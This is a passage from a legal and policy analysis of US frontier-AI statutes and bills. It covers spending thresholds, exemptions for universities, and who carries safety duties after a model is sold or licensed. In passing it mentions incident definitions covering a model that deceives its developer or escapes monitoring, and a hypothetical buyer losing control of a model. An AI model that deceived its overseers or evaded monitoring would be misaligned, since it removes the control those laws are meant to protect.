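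As in New York, only companies that considered themselves large would register, and even they would not have to report their spending. The working group had warned about laws that let companies decide whether they are covered, because many may decide that they are not. The problem is less serious here than it was for a $100 million training run, since few companies could hide $1 billion in spending from investors, suppliers and the press. It would still be hard to prove that a company had spent $1.1 billion if it claimed to have spent $900 million.

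### Capable developers with small budgets

A developer's research budget depends on its efficiency and local wages as well as its ambition. For example, Z.ai would spend about $650 million on research compute in three years at the rate Denain and Wu reported. Whether its total spending reached $1 billion would depend on how much it spent on salaries and data.

By Ball's own account, the difficulty is likely to grow. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he wrote that better training methods and cheaper compute make a given capability about ten times cheaper within about a year. If he is right, a capability that costs one laboratory $1 billion this year will cost another about $100 million next year. The second laboratory would be far below any of these spending thresholds, and if better methods had also reduced its compute below 10^26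 operations, it would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act.

Whether this counts against a spending test depends on the law's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want governments to learn about new dangers early, from the organisations likely to meet them first. A spending test serves that aim well because those organisations spend a great deal. A law that aims to keep dangerous abilities under control after they have spread needs a different test, because by then many developers can afford them.

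### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

Raising the thresholds will sometimes make sense. Inflation and growing investment will push more companies past $1 billion, and Maldonado cites a projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. Without changes, a law written for a handful of developers could cover dozens.

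Cheaper AI, by contrast, creates a need to lower the threshold. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 45% a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, $1 billion will buy as much computing in five years as $6.4 billion buys now. A developer just under the threshold could then do research on a scale that only the leading companies can afford today. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, and set thresholds that include the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. But if those advances let a developer spending $500 million build a dangerous model, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to include it.

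Legislators may have wanted to prevent an agency from extending the law to companies that Congress had chosen to leave out, a fair concern after the arguments over start-ups in California. But other designs allow more flexibility. ARI's proposed regulator would adjust the compute threshold up or down on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a capability-based definition. The European Commission can also amend the EU's threshold. Congress could keep more control by letting the Under Secretary propose a lower threshold that would take effect only if Congress approved it.

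Ball and Ramakrishnan expected spending thresholds to need fewer changes than compute thresholds, because companies change more slowly than models. The group of leading companies probably does change more slowly, but this is less true of their budgets. For example, Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023.

### The bill's prospects

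Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that the stand-alone bill is drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026) page showed no committee activity that July.

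The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The FRONTIER Act would have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature in about four weeks, which is very unlikely. A member could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. The sponsors could then change the text, including the affiliate definition and the $50 million revenue condition.

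## When are universities exempt?

Laws that measure a developer's size by revenue could count a research university as large after it trains a single frontier model, even one it never sells. Columbia and Stanford, for example, each take in billions of dollars a year from students, patients and research grants. No university appears to have trained a frontier model yet, but New York's legislature still exempted academic research in both versions of the RAISE Act. SB 53, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act have no such exemption.

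### New York's two exemptions

The original act put its exemption in the definition of a large developer, while the amended act lists exceptions in a separate section. The table compares the wording of the New York State Senate's signed text and its replacement.

| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | "Accredited colleges and universities" | "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" |
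| Work | "academic research" | "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models" |
| Limit | "to the extent that" they are doing it | "to the extent" they are doing it |
| Effect | They are not large developers | Nothing in the act applies to them |
| Empire AI | Not mentioned | Wholly exempt |

Under the original act, a university that was not a large developer had no duties. The amended act also has a lighter tier of duties for frontier developers that are not large. If legislators had only excluded universities from the definition of a large frontier developer, a university with a frontier model would still have had to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The new wording exempts universities from both tiers, so the act does not require a New York university to tell the state if it loses control of a research model and someone is injured.

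The amendment also limited the exemption to universities "in New York state". The act covers any frontier model that operates in New York, wherever the developer trained it, so Stanford could have duties under the act for a model that Columbia could have trained and shared without them. A university based elsewhere might argue that a campus in Manhattan qualifies it for the exemption. Others might challenge the distinction in court, since the US Constitution limits how far a state may favour its own institutions over outside competitors.

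The words "regarding artificial intelligence models" probably exclude less, because a university that trains a general-purpose model on this scale will almost always be studying the model itself. But a climate institute that trained one purely as a forecasting tool would be doing research on the climate, and could fail to qualify for the exemption under a strict reading.

Summaries tend to omit these limits. For example, Morrison Foerster describes accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research as exempt but doesn't mention the requirement that they be in New York.

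### What "to the extent" protects

The exemption covers an activity, so a university can be exempt for one use of a model and have duties for another. Suppose Columbia trains a frontier model and its computer scientists publish papers on how it works. That is academic research. If the university then sells access to companies, the sales are not. Doctors who use the model to draft patients' notes are probably not doing research either, unless they are running a study, and students who use it for coursework are being taught. *(Teaching and research are different activities, and the act mentions only research.)*

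The act has no grace period when an activity falls outside the exemption, so the duties can apply quickly. Columbia would already have trained a frontier model, so given its revenue, it would need a safety framework and a current disclosure statement as soon as it began selling access.

Neither version defines academic research. One possible test comes from US export-control rules, which treat research as "fundamental" when the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. New York could adopt a similar test by regulation, since the amended act lets the office that administers it make rules. According to EconoTimes, that office is the Department of Financial Services' Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

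### The exemption for Empire AI

Empire AI is a shared computing project for New York's researchers. Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* lists seven founding institutions: Cornell, Columbia, New York University (NYU), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems (SUNY and CUNY), and the Flatiron Institute. The state committed $275 million to a computing centre on the University at Buffalo's campus.

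The amended act exempts two legal bodies, the consortium and the institute, which it identifies by reference to the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024). The institute is a state-owned centre, and the consortium is the not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages it. Neither is clearly an accredited college, so without their own exemption they might have had duties that their member universities did not.

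Their exemption isn't limited by the phrase "to the extent", so the act would not apply even if the consortium trained a frontier model and sold access to it. The state largely pays for the project and has other ways to control it, but none of them requires the consortium to publish anything about its models' risks.

The exemption does not cover everyone who uses the machines. The Flatiron Institute is a research division of a private foundation, the Simons Foundation, not a college, so it would need another basis for exemption if it trained a frontier model. Businesses may also use the centre. *N.Y. Urban Development Corporation Act § 16-II* requires yearly reports on the centre to count the small businesses that had access to its supercomputers. The first report is due in May 2027, according to Counsel Stack's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2026). A start-up that trained a frontier model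 there would be the developer and have the same duties as if it had rented the chips from Amazon.

### Public universities may not be "persons"

Under the New York and Illinois acts, a frontier developer has to be a "person". Both acts define the word with a list of bodies, such as partnerships and corporations, that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that the bodies earlier in the list must be nongovernmental too. A public university may therefore fall outside the acts, whatever it does with its models.

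Other New York law supports treating SUNY and CUNY as governmental. Public.Law's *N.Y. Economic Development Law Section 141* names both in its definition of "agency". That definition applies only to its own part of the law, but a court would probably also treat them as governmental under the RAISE Act.

Because the definition leaves out public bodies, SUNY could sell a frontier model commercially without any of the duties Columbia would have for selling the same model. Illinois has no academic exemption, so the difference there affects pure research too. Northwestern and the University of Chicago, which are private, would have duties if they trained a frontier model, while the University of Illinois probably would not. The definition may leave out public bodies because a legislature can give orders to a public university directly, but no legislature is required to do so.

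The exemption for colleges may not cover some sponsored research. The Research Foundation for SUNY, a private non-profit corporation, manages much of SUNY's outside funding. If the foundation signed the contracts for a training run and held the rights in the model, it could count as a "person" under the law, and it is not itself a college.

### A hospital's income can make a university large

New York's original spending test would have excluded nearly every university, so the exemption made little difference. It matters more under the revenue test, because a large university can exceed the threshold. Columbia's accounts for the year to June 2024 show about $6.6 billion in operating revenue, thirteen times the threshold. Government grants and contracts provided about $1.3 billion, and tuition and medical care each brought in more than $1 billion. The act counts all gross revenue, even though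 none of this comes from selling AI.

The affiliate rule can add to a university's total. NYU controls its hospital system, NYU Langone, so the hospitals' billions would count. NewYork-Presbyterian, where Columbia's doctors work, is called an affiliated hospital, but it is a separate organisation that is not under common control with Columbia, so it is not legally an affiliate.

Only the compute threshold can still keep a university like Columbia from meeting the size test, and reaching that threshold can cost less than 1% of Columbia's yearly revenue.

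California's SB 53 would treat a private university as it treats a company, because the law has "no broad explicit university exemption", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Stanford would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. The University of California's position is less certain. The definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces do not define "person", and courts sometimes read general words like this to exclude public bodies.

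In all three states, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. Illinois adds "researching" to that list, so Northwestern could share a frontier model with other laboratories for study without publishing a transparency report. It would still have to write a safety framework from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers any "entity" in interstate or foreign commerce, a term broad enough to include public universities. However, its $1 billion spending condition keeps most universities out of the more heavily regulated large tier without mentioning them. Columbia, for example, would have to spend about 5% of its revenue on AI for three years to meet that condition. A university with a frontier model would still have to produce transparency and incident reports, which New York's act does not require for academic research.

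The table shows the likely position of a university with over $500 million in revenue and a frontier model that it uses only for AI research in its home state.

| Law or bill | Private university | Public university |
|---|---|---|
| Amended RAISE Act | Exempt | Exempt, and probably not a "person" |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Unclear |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Probably not a "person" |
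| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier, unless it spends $1 billion on AI | Probably the same |

### Europe exempts the research

Universities, charities and companies can all use two research exclusions in the EU's AI Act. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

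A model that serves both researchers and paying customers does not qualify, because the exemption requires that it be used solely for research. The exclusion for work done before a model is marketed is broader, and it helps companies most because they do a great deal of this work. New York's act takes nearly the opposite approach to large companies, extending their duties to internal use.

European universities may need these exclusions sooner than American ones need theirs. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released an open model called Apertus in 2025 with the country's national supercomputing centre. It has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

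6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a sixteenth of the American threshold but already 63% of the EU's line for systemic risk.

### How close are universities to 10^26?

Most university machines are far too small to perform 10^26 operations in a practical amount of time. Stanford's Marlowe cluster, with 248 H100s, would need 32 years at 40% of peak speed. Empire AI's 2025 Beta system has roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If they perform like B200s, they would need about 12 years with 16-bit numbers, or 6 with 8-bit numbers. Hundreds of research groups share these machines, so no group will get a whole cluster for that long.

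Larger public supercomputers could in theory reach the threshold. The University of Texas at Austin planned its Horizon supercomputer, due in 2026, with about 4,000 Blackwell chips. On the same assumptions, Horizon could perform 10^26 operations in less than eleven months if it did nothing else. Because it serves researchers across the United States, the obstacle to reserving it for that long is more political than technical.

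A consortium of universities that wanted a frontier model badly enough could probably afford to train one. The $275 million that New York committed to Empire AI would rent enough B200 time for two 16-bit training runs of 10^26 operations, or four 8-bit ones. The state is unlikely to spend all of that on one model, though, because it is paying for a building and a shared service.

If computing per dollar keeps improving by 45% a year, a team with Apertus's budget would reach 10^26 operations in about seven and a half years. A university could reach that level much sooner if a company donated computing time.

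### Four hard cases

Suppose a chip company gives NYU $80 million of computing time, and NYU's researchers design a frontier model, run the training and publish what they learn. NYU is exempt because it trained the model and the work looks like academic research. The company only paid for the work, so it is probably not a developer. Outside funding alone cannot disqualify a university, since most academic research depends on it.

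The answer could change if, under the contract, the company chose the design, could block publication and kept the weights for its own products. NYU would then look more like a contractor, and the company, which has no exemption, might be the one that trained the model. Because the law doesn't define academic research, who controls publication and the weights seems a better guide than who provides the money.

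The exemption is harder to apply to joint training. Suppose Cornell and a start-up each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one model. Neither has used enough compute alone to be a frontier developer, but New York counts a joint venture as one person, so together they are one. Cornell's share may be exempt research, but nothing suggests that the exemption extends to the start-up, which would probably be left with whatever duties the group has. Cornell's revenue might even put the start-up in the tier with heavier duties. If its partner were SUNY instead, the start-up could argue that there was no group of persons, because SUNY does not count as a person. Legislators are unlikely to have intended either result.

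A third difficulty arises when professors leave to found a company. The spin-out is not a university, so the exemption does not cover any frontier model it trains. Universities usually keep only a minority stake, in which case their revenue does not count toward the spin-out's. If Columbia kept 60%, its $6.6 billion in revenue would count, and the spin-out would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. The same might not be true of a spin-out controlled by SUNY, because an affiliate must also be a "person" and SUNY may not be one. It is less clear how the current acts apply to a company that takes over a finished model from a university and trains nothing itself.

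Disputes may be most likely over the release of weights, because academics routinely publish their models so that others can check and extend the work. Publication is normally part of research, which suggests that releasing weights alongside a paper is exempt in New York. Running a free public chatbot on the same model looks more like offering a service. Yet releasing the weights could be more dangerous, since the university can switch off a chatbot but cannot recall copies of a model, and an exemption based on academic purpose does not account for that difference.

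### Whom should the law exempt?

The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that NYU and Cornell were members of the AI Alliance, a group that campaigned against the original bill and had called it "unworkable". Membership does not show that either university agreed with the campaign, but a university could have had reason to, despite being exempt. The exemption protects a university when it trains a model, while most academics work with models that companies have published. In a letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance warned that the bill would in effect block the release of frontier open-source models in the state.

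The AI Alliance also complained that the bill had no general exception for research and development or internal use. Such an exception would be fairer to non-profit laboratories such as the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models, data and training code much as a university might but is not a college. However, frontier companies could call most of their unreleased work research. Exempting that work would remove the duties concerning stolen weights and loss of control at the stage when those dangers may first appear.

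Exempting whole institutions, as New York does for Empire AI, provides certainty because nobody has to decide whether a particular experiment is academic. But the exemption also covers the institution's commercial work, and it could attract companies looking for a partner with no duties. A dangerous model is no safer on a campus, where students and visitors come and go and security is often looser than at a company.

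The case for no exemption is reasonable. Hardly any university is near the threshold, and one that can pay for a frontier training run can also write a transparency report. But heavier duties, such as yearly audits, are more of a burden. Columbia's revenue is mostly committed to patients, students and existing grants, so the $6.6 billion total is a poor guide to whether its computer science department can pay for those audits. Academics also do much of the independent work on how models fail, and a law that discouraged them from studying large models would reduce that scrutiny.

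New York's university exemption could matter more under a proposed second act. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require independent audits, give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models and potentially limit their computing resources. If the second act kept the present exemption, these measures would not apply to research at New York's universities but would still apply to universities in other states.

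The amended act would work better with the original act's formula than with its replacement. A rule that universities doing academic research are not *large* frontier developers would exempt them from the framework, the registration and the fees. They would still have to report critical safety incidents, but this requires almost nothing of them unless an incident occurs.

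## Who carries the duties after a model is sold?

A developer can sell a frontier model outright, including the weights and every right to use them. Such sales have been rare so far because developers usually sell access to a model, and a buyer that wants more than access usually buys the whole company. A model is most likely to be sold on its own when a laboratory fails, since the weights may then be its most valuable asset. The original RAISE Act had a rule for such sales, but the three current acts do not, so it is unclear whether anyone has duties for a frontier model after the company that trained it sells it.

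### The transfer clause

The rule was the last sentence of the definition of a large developer in the New York State Senate's signed text. A buyer became the model's large developer if the sale met four conditions:

- The seller transferred the "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model.
- Those rights included the right to resell it.
- The seller kept none of the rights for itself.
- The buyer was a "person", which probably excluded government bodies.

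The buyer's size and spending made no difference. A company with three employees that paid one dollar for a frontier model would have become its large developer that day. It would have needed a safety protocol before running the model, even if only its own staff used it. The original act, unlike the amended one, counted a developer's own use as deploying a model.

The clause relied on intellectual property, which doesn't fit AI models well. Companies protect weights mainly as trade secrets, because it is unsettled whether copyright covers numbers that a computer produces in training. The clause also didn't address copies, so a seller could have given up every right while the weights stayed on its backup drives, where they could be stolen.

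The wording may also have covered more sales than legislators intended, because the seller only had to be "a person" and not a large developer. Suppose a company had distilled a single frontier model for $7 million, and so had no duties because its total was far below $100 million. If it had sold the model, the buyer would, on a literal reading, have become a large developer. A court might have avoided this result by reading "subsequently" to mean after the seller itself had become a large developer.

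### What the clause left open

The buyer had to comply with the act "after such transfer", so the seller presumably remained liable for anything it had done before. The act also let a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm or a violation, which would have helped a buyer accused of the seller's mistakes.

A sale made before a reporting deadline had passed would have been harder to resolve. Suppose a laboratory learned at noon on Monday that someone had stolen a model's weights, and sold the model on Wednesday. Its 72 hours to report the theft would have ended at noon on Thursday, when the buyer was already the large developer. The buyer's 72 hours would have started only when it learned of the theft, and the act did not require the seller to tell the buyer. The seller would probably still have had to report, because its duty arose on Monday, but it could have argued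 that the duty passed to the buyer with the model.

The clause did not require the seller to hand over the safety protocol and test results that the act made it keep. These records had to be kept until five years after the buyer stopped using the model, but the clause gave the seller no way to know when that happened. A careful buyer would have asked for the records in the contract. If the buyer did not ask and the seller was closing down, the records might have been lost.

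The seller's own status was uncertain too. After the sale, the seller still "has trained" a frontier model and "has spent" over $100 million. But the clause made the buyer "the large developer", which suggests that the buyer replaced the seller for that model only. A seller with a second frontier model would have kept its duties for that one. A seller with no other models would have had few duties left, but if it later distilled a frontier model for $6 million, it would immediately have become a large developer again because its earlier spending still counted.

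A developer could also have sold a model to its own subsidiary. If the subsidiary had no money, the attorney general could have won a $10 million penalty and collected nothing. The New York State Assembly's first version of the bill would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. The signed text dropped this requirement but kept the transfer clause word for word. The state could still have argued that parent and subsidiary were acting in concert and so counted as one person.

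### Every seller, or only universities?

The clause came directly after the exemption for universities doing academic research, and some lawyers read the two together. In its summary of the bill, the law firm Baker McKenzie listed both under "Carveout" and joined them with "However". Loring (2026) went further in *New York's RAISE Act*, writing that universities were exempt "only if they don't subsequently transfer intellectual property rights to commercial entities".

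On this university-only reading, the clause closed a loophole. Without it, a university could have trained a frontier model and sold it to a company that had never trained one, and neither would have had any duties. The reading also explains "subsequently", which would mean after the academic research.

The text better supports reading the clause to cover every seller. The legislature wrote "colleges and universities" in the previous sentence but "a person" in this one, and the act defined "person" to include companies and individuals. The legislature could have repeated the earlier words if it had wanted to limit the clause to universities. A state university is probably not a "person" under the act, so a clause aimed at universities would have missed SUNY and CUNY.

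The condition that the seller keep no rights is also hard to explain if the clause was only about universities. When a company sells a model but keeps some rights, the clause does not apply, and the company remains the large developer and keeps the duties. When a university does the same, it may remain exempt, and the buyer does not become a large developer, so there may be no one with the duties. Universities often keep the right to use their inventions for research, so a clause meant to stop laundering through universities would have failed in the most common case.

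Loring's version also misstates the clause, which put duties on the buyer and did not take the exemption away from the university. A university that sold a model might have lost its exemption for the sale itself, but only because selling is not academic research. The buyer did not have to be a commercial entity either. Loring presented the condition as part of the law that would take effect in 2027, but it is not in that law. Loring was writing on January 2, 2026, days before legislators introduced the replacement text.

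The every-seller and university-only readings both cover sales by private universities, so they differ only when the seller is a company. In that case, the university-only reading would have left the seller as the large developer of a model it no longer controlled, while a buyer that had trained no models would have had no duties. Preventing laundering may well have been one reason for the clause, but its wording was not limited to that purpose.

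### What the amended act does instead

The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), has no transfer clause. Its duties fall on whoever trained a frontier model or began to train one. Read literally, the text does not make a company of any size a frontier developer for buying a finished model. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could buy a frontier model and run it for millions of customers without owing New York a safety framework, transparency report or incident report.

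The seller remains a frontier developer, but it may have no duties for the model it sold. It must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", and its framework must apply to its own frontier models. If these are the models it owns, its duties for the sold model end with the sale. If they are the models it trained, it must keep reporting incidents at another company, even though it may never hear about them. The act's definition of a critical safety incident gives some support to the second meaning, because it includes a model deceiving "its frontier developer", which can only be whoever trained it. However, that part of the definition does not cover a model that deceives its new owner to escape monitoring, because the new owner is not a frontier developer.

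The legislature's repeal of an express transfer rule is, in this case, only weak evidence that it did not want duties to move to the buyer. Hochul replaced the whole text with California's, and there is no sign that anyone considered the clause separately.

The amended act attaches two duties to a sale. The first is to publish a transparency report. Selling a model makes it available to a third party, which counts as deploying it, so a frontier developer that sells a model it has never released must publish the report by the time of the sale. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments. If the seller has already released the model, selling it unchanged requires no new report.

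The second duty is to renew the disclosure statement. A large frontier developer must do this every two years, "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", or when the information in the statement changes materially. The statement does not have to name the developer's models or their buyers, so the version renewed after a transfer could be identical to the old one. The law also does not say how many days the developer has to renew. And a large frontier developer needs a current statement only to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, so a seller that has sold its last model and left the business may not have to renew at all.

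The Department of Financial Services could fix part of this without new legislation. It decides what information the statement must contain, so it could ask sellers to name the model, the buyer and the date of the sale. It probably could not classify buyers as frontier developers by rule, because the legislature has already defined the term.

Under the revenue test, a company could also become a large frontier developer after it no longer has a frontier model. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in yearly revenue sells its only frontier model for $600 million. If the price counts as gross revenue, the start-up becomes a large frontier developer the following January.

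### Does "any person" include the buyer?

The best argument that a buyer has some duty comes from section 1428(5), which sets the penalty for failing to register. It applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. A buyer that runs the model for customers operates it. The legislature wrote "large frontier developer" elsewhere in the same section, so it may have chosen the broader wording on purpose.

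The argument has several weaknesses. The penalty applies when there is no statement "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. Penalty clauses also normally enforce existing duties rather than create new ones. Finally, the term "large frontier model" is undefined. If it means a model that belongs to a large frontier developer, the model stops being one when a buyer that isn't a large frontier developer acquires it.

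Even if a court accepted the argument, the buyer would only have to file a statement and pay its share of the state's costs, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, about $365,000 a year. It would still not have to assess the model's risks or report losing control of the model. An agency could reasonably try this argument against a buyer that refused to identify itself, but the argument would not replace a transfer rule.

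### California, Illinois and the federal bill

California's act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer by who trained the model and has no transfer clause. It does not require disclosure statements, so the sale of a released model need not appear in any filing.

Illinois has the same gap as New York, with small differences. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires large frontier developers to renew their statements every year as well as when a model is transferred, and its penalty clause has the same "any person" wording. It defines a frontier developer in the present tense, as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, so a seller that has stopped training could argue that it is no longer a frontier developer. A court would probably reject this argument, since most of the duties concern finished models,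 but New York's definition avoids the question by using "has trained".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) also defines a developer as whoever trained the model. A large frontier developer would have to renew its disclosure statement by the date of the transfer, which is clearer than New York's rule. The penalty for not having a current statement would be $10,000 a day, but it would apply only to large frontier developers, so no one could argue that it covers a buyer as "any person".

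The bill does pass a duty on to a model's buyer in one situation. If the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order to stop or restrict the use of a model, the order also binds the developer's "successors and assigns", which should include a buyer. The order covers modified versions of the model, and penalties run up to $10 million per violation per day. But the Secretary can issue such an order only against a frontier developer. If a laboratory sells the model before any order exists, the Secretary may have no power over the buyer, which did not train the model.

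The bill's limits on state law could also stop states from closing the gap themselves. For those limits only, the bill defines a developer as an entity that builds, trains "or owns" a model. A buyer would therefore count as a developer under the limits on state law but not under the bill's federal requirements. States could still apply consumer protection and similar laws to companies' use of AI systems. But they could not restore New York's transfer clause in its old form, because it mainly gave owners the kinds of duties that the bill reserves for federal law.

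### Buying the company instead of the model

The gap exists only when the buyer acquires the model without the company. If the buyer purchases the laboratory's shares instead, the laboratory continues as the same legal person. It is still the frontier developer because it trained the model, and it remains responsible for its unpaid penalties and pending deadlines. If the buyer gains control, the buyer's revenue also counts under the affiliate rule. The laboratory would probably have to renew its New York disclosure statement because its owners have changed.

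When two companies merge, New York's Business Corporation Law makes the surviving company liable for the obligations and penalties of both. In Delaware, where many American technology companies are incorporated, the survivor takes on both companies' duties as well as their debts. It would therefore have a weak case if it tried to avoid a developer's duties by claiming it had trained no models, even though the AI acts do not mention mergers. Buyers often avoid the issue by merging a new subsidiary into the laboratory, so that the laboratory survives and the result is the same as in a share purchase.

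In an asset purchase, the buyer takes chosen items, such as the weights, the training code and the customer contracts. The general rule in the United States is that it does not take on the seller's liabilities. New York's highest court set out the usual exceptions in *Schumacher v. Richards Shear Co.* (1983). The buyer is liable if:

- it agreed to take on the liabilities, expressly or by implication
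- the deal was in substance a merger
- the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller
- the parties made the deal fraudulently, to escape the liabilities

Courts decide whether a deal was in substance a merger by looking at whether the seller's owners now own part of the buyer, whether the seller closed soon after the deal, and whether the same people carried on the same business. If a laboratory moved its model, staff and offices into a new company in exchange for shares and then dissolved, the new company would probably have to pay the laboratory's penalties. A company that paid cash for the weights and hired none of the staff almost certainly would not have to.

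California adds another exception. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), a case about a defective ladder, the state's highest court held that a buyer that keeps making the seller's line of products can be liable for injuries from units the seller had already sold. New York's highest court declined to adopt this rule in 2006. California's rule could help a person injured by an AI model, if a court accepted that a model is a product, but it is not meant to help a state collect a penalty.

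All these exceptions concern the seller's past conduct. They can determine who is liable for a report that the laboratory failed to file in May, but they are much less help in determining who must file one in September. A court that found a buyer to be a mere continuation of the laboratory might also treat it as the company that trained the model. That would be a sensible extension of the exception, but it would not apply to an ordinary buyer.

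Bankruptcy weakens the exceptions further. Federal law lets a bankrupt company sell assets "free and clear" of other people's interests in them, and courts have often let such sales block claims against the buyer over the seller's conduct. Bankruptcy sales therefore give buyers the most protection, and they are also the sales most likely to separate a model from its developer.

### How drug law handles a sale

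Other laws show that a transfer rule can be simple. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States, and it can sell that approval to another company. FDA regulations (title 21, section 314.72) require both the seller and the buyer to notify the agency in writing. The seller states that it has transferred all rights in the application. The buyer signs an application form, gives the date of the change, and commits to the promises and conditions that the seller had agreed to. The buyer must also confirm that it has a complete copy of the approved application and the required records, or request a copy of the application from the FDA's files. The buyer then takes on the continuing duties, including reporting harmful side effects.

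The two versions of the RAISE Act each contain part of this arrangement.

| | Drug approval | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties after the sale? | Buyer | Buyer | Unclear |
| Who notifies the government? | Buyer and seller | Nobody | Seller, if it still has to file |
| Does the buyer take on the seller's safety commitments? | Yes | No, it writes its own protocol | No |
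| Must the buyer have the seller's safety records? | Yes, or request a copy of the application | No | No |

The comparison is limited because a drug's buyer cannot lawfully market it without the approval, which gives the buyer a strong reason to notify the FDA. The AI acts do not require permission for a model, and a buyer with no duties gains nothing by writing to the state. The FDA also has the approved application on file, while New York may have no copy of a model's test results. A transfer rule for AI would therefore need a penalty for failing to give notice and a duty on the seller to hand over its records before the sale.

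### One sale under both texts

Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in yearly revenue spent $300 million on compute to train a frontier model and never released it. On June 1, 2027, it sells the model for $40 million in cash to a company with 12 employees and $3 million in revenue. The laboratory keeps no rights to the model, and the buyer offers it to customers in New York without training it further. In August the buyer loses control of the model, and the model's actions injure someone in a way that points to a risk of much greater harm. The table applies both texts to this case, treating the original as if it had taken effect.

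| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's duties at the sale | Have a safety protocol; do not sell if this creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a transparency report with risk summaries; renew its disclosure statement if it remains in the business |
| Buyer's status from June 1 | Large developer | Not a frontier developer |
| Safety plan for the buyer's use of the model | Buyer must write and publish one first | None clearly required |
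| Report of the August incident | Buyer, within 72 hours | Buyer has no clear duty; laboratory only if the model still counts as "its" model |
| Buyer's maximum penalty for not reporting | $10 million for a first violation | None |

Under the original act, the buyer could have faced a penalty of more than three times its yearly revenue, and it would have needed a full safety protocol on its first day. These rules might have discouraged small companies from buying frontier models, or led them to insist that the laboratory help with safety as part of the deal. Both effects seem acceptable for a model that cost $300 million to train, although a grace period of a month or two would have been fairer to a buyer taking over a service that customers already relied on.

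The model is as dangerous as it was in May, but under the amended act the heavier duties no longer clearly apply to anyone. Under the "any person" argument, the state could at most charge the buyer $1,000 a day, or $214,000 by the end of December. If the same company had bought the laboratory's shares instead, the laboratory would still have had to follow its framework and report the injury. Companies usually choose between these two kinds of deal for tax and liability reasons, which have nothing to do with how safe the model is.

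A compromise between the two texts would make the buyer a frontier developer from the date of the sale, with its tier depending on the revenue test. The 12-person company would then have to report the August incident but would not need a framework, while the bank with $50 billion in revenue would need one. This rule would fit the structure of all three state acts and could be added to each in one sentence. It would still let a rich laboratory end the heavier duties by selling to a small company, so legislators might also require the buyer to keep following the seller's framework for that model, much as the buyer of a drug approval takes on the seller's promises.

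## What if a model is licensed, released openly or modified by others?

Developers seldom sell a frontier model outright. More often they license it, letting another company use it while they keep ownership. The original RAISE Act's transfer clause moved the duties only if the developer gave up every right in the model, so a developer that licensed its model kept them. The current acts usually give the same result, because they depend on who trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York.

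An exclusive licence would not normally have counted as a transfer, because the transfer clause applied only if the developer kept none of its rights. A licensor usually keeps several, such as the rights to collect royalties, sue over breaches and take the model back when the licence ends. A developer that wanted to shed its duties could still have argued that an exclusive licence can stop even the owner from using the model, and that US copyright law classes it as a transfer of ownership. But only a permanent, exclusive licence that covered every use, and that the licensee could sell on, would have come close to a sale. Courts in patent cases treat such a licence as a sale whatever the parties call it, and a court might have done the same here.

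### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

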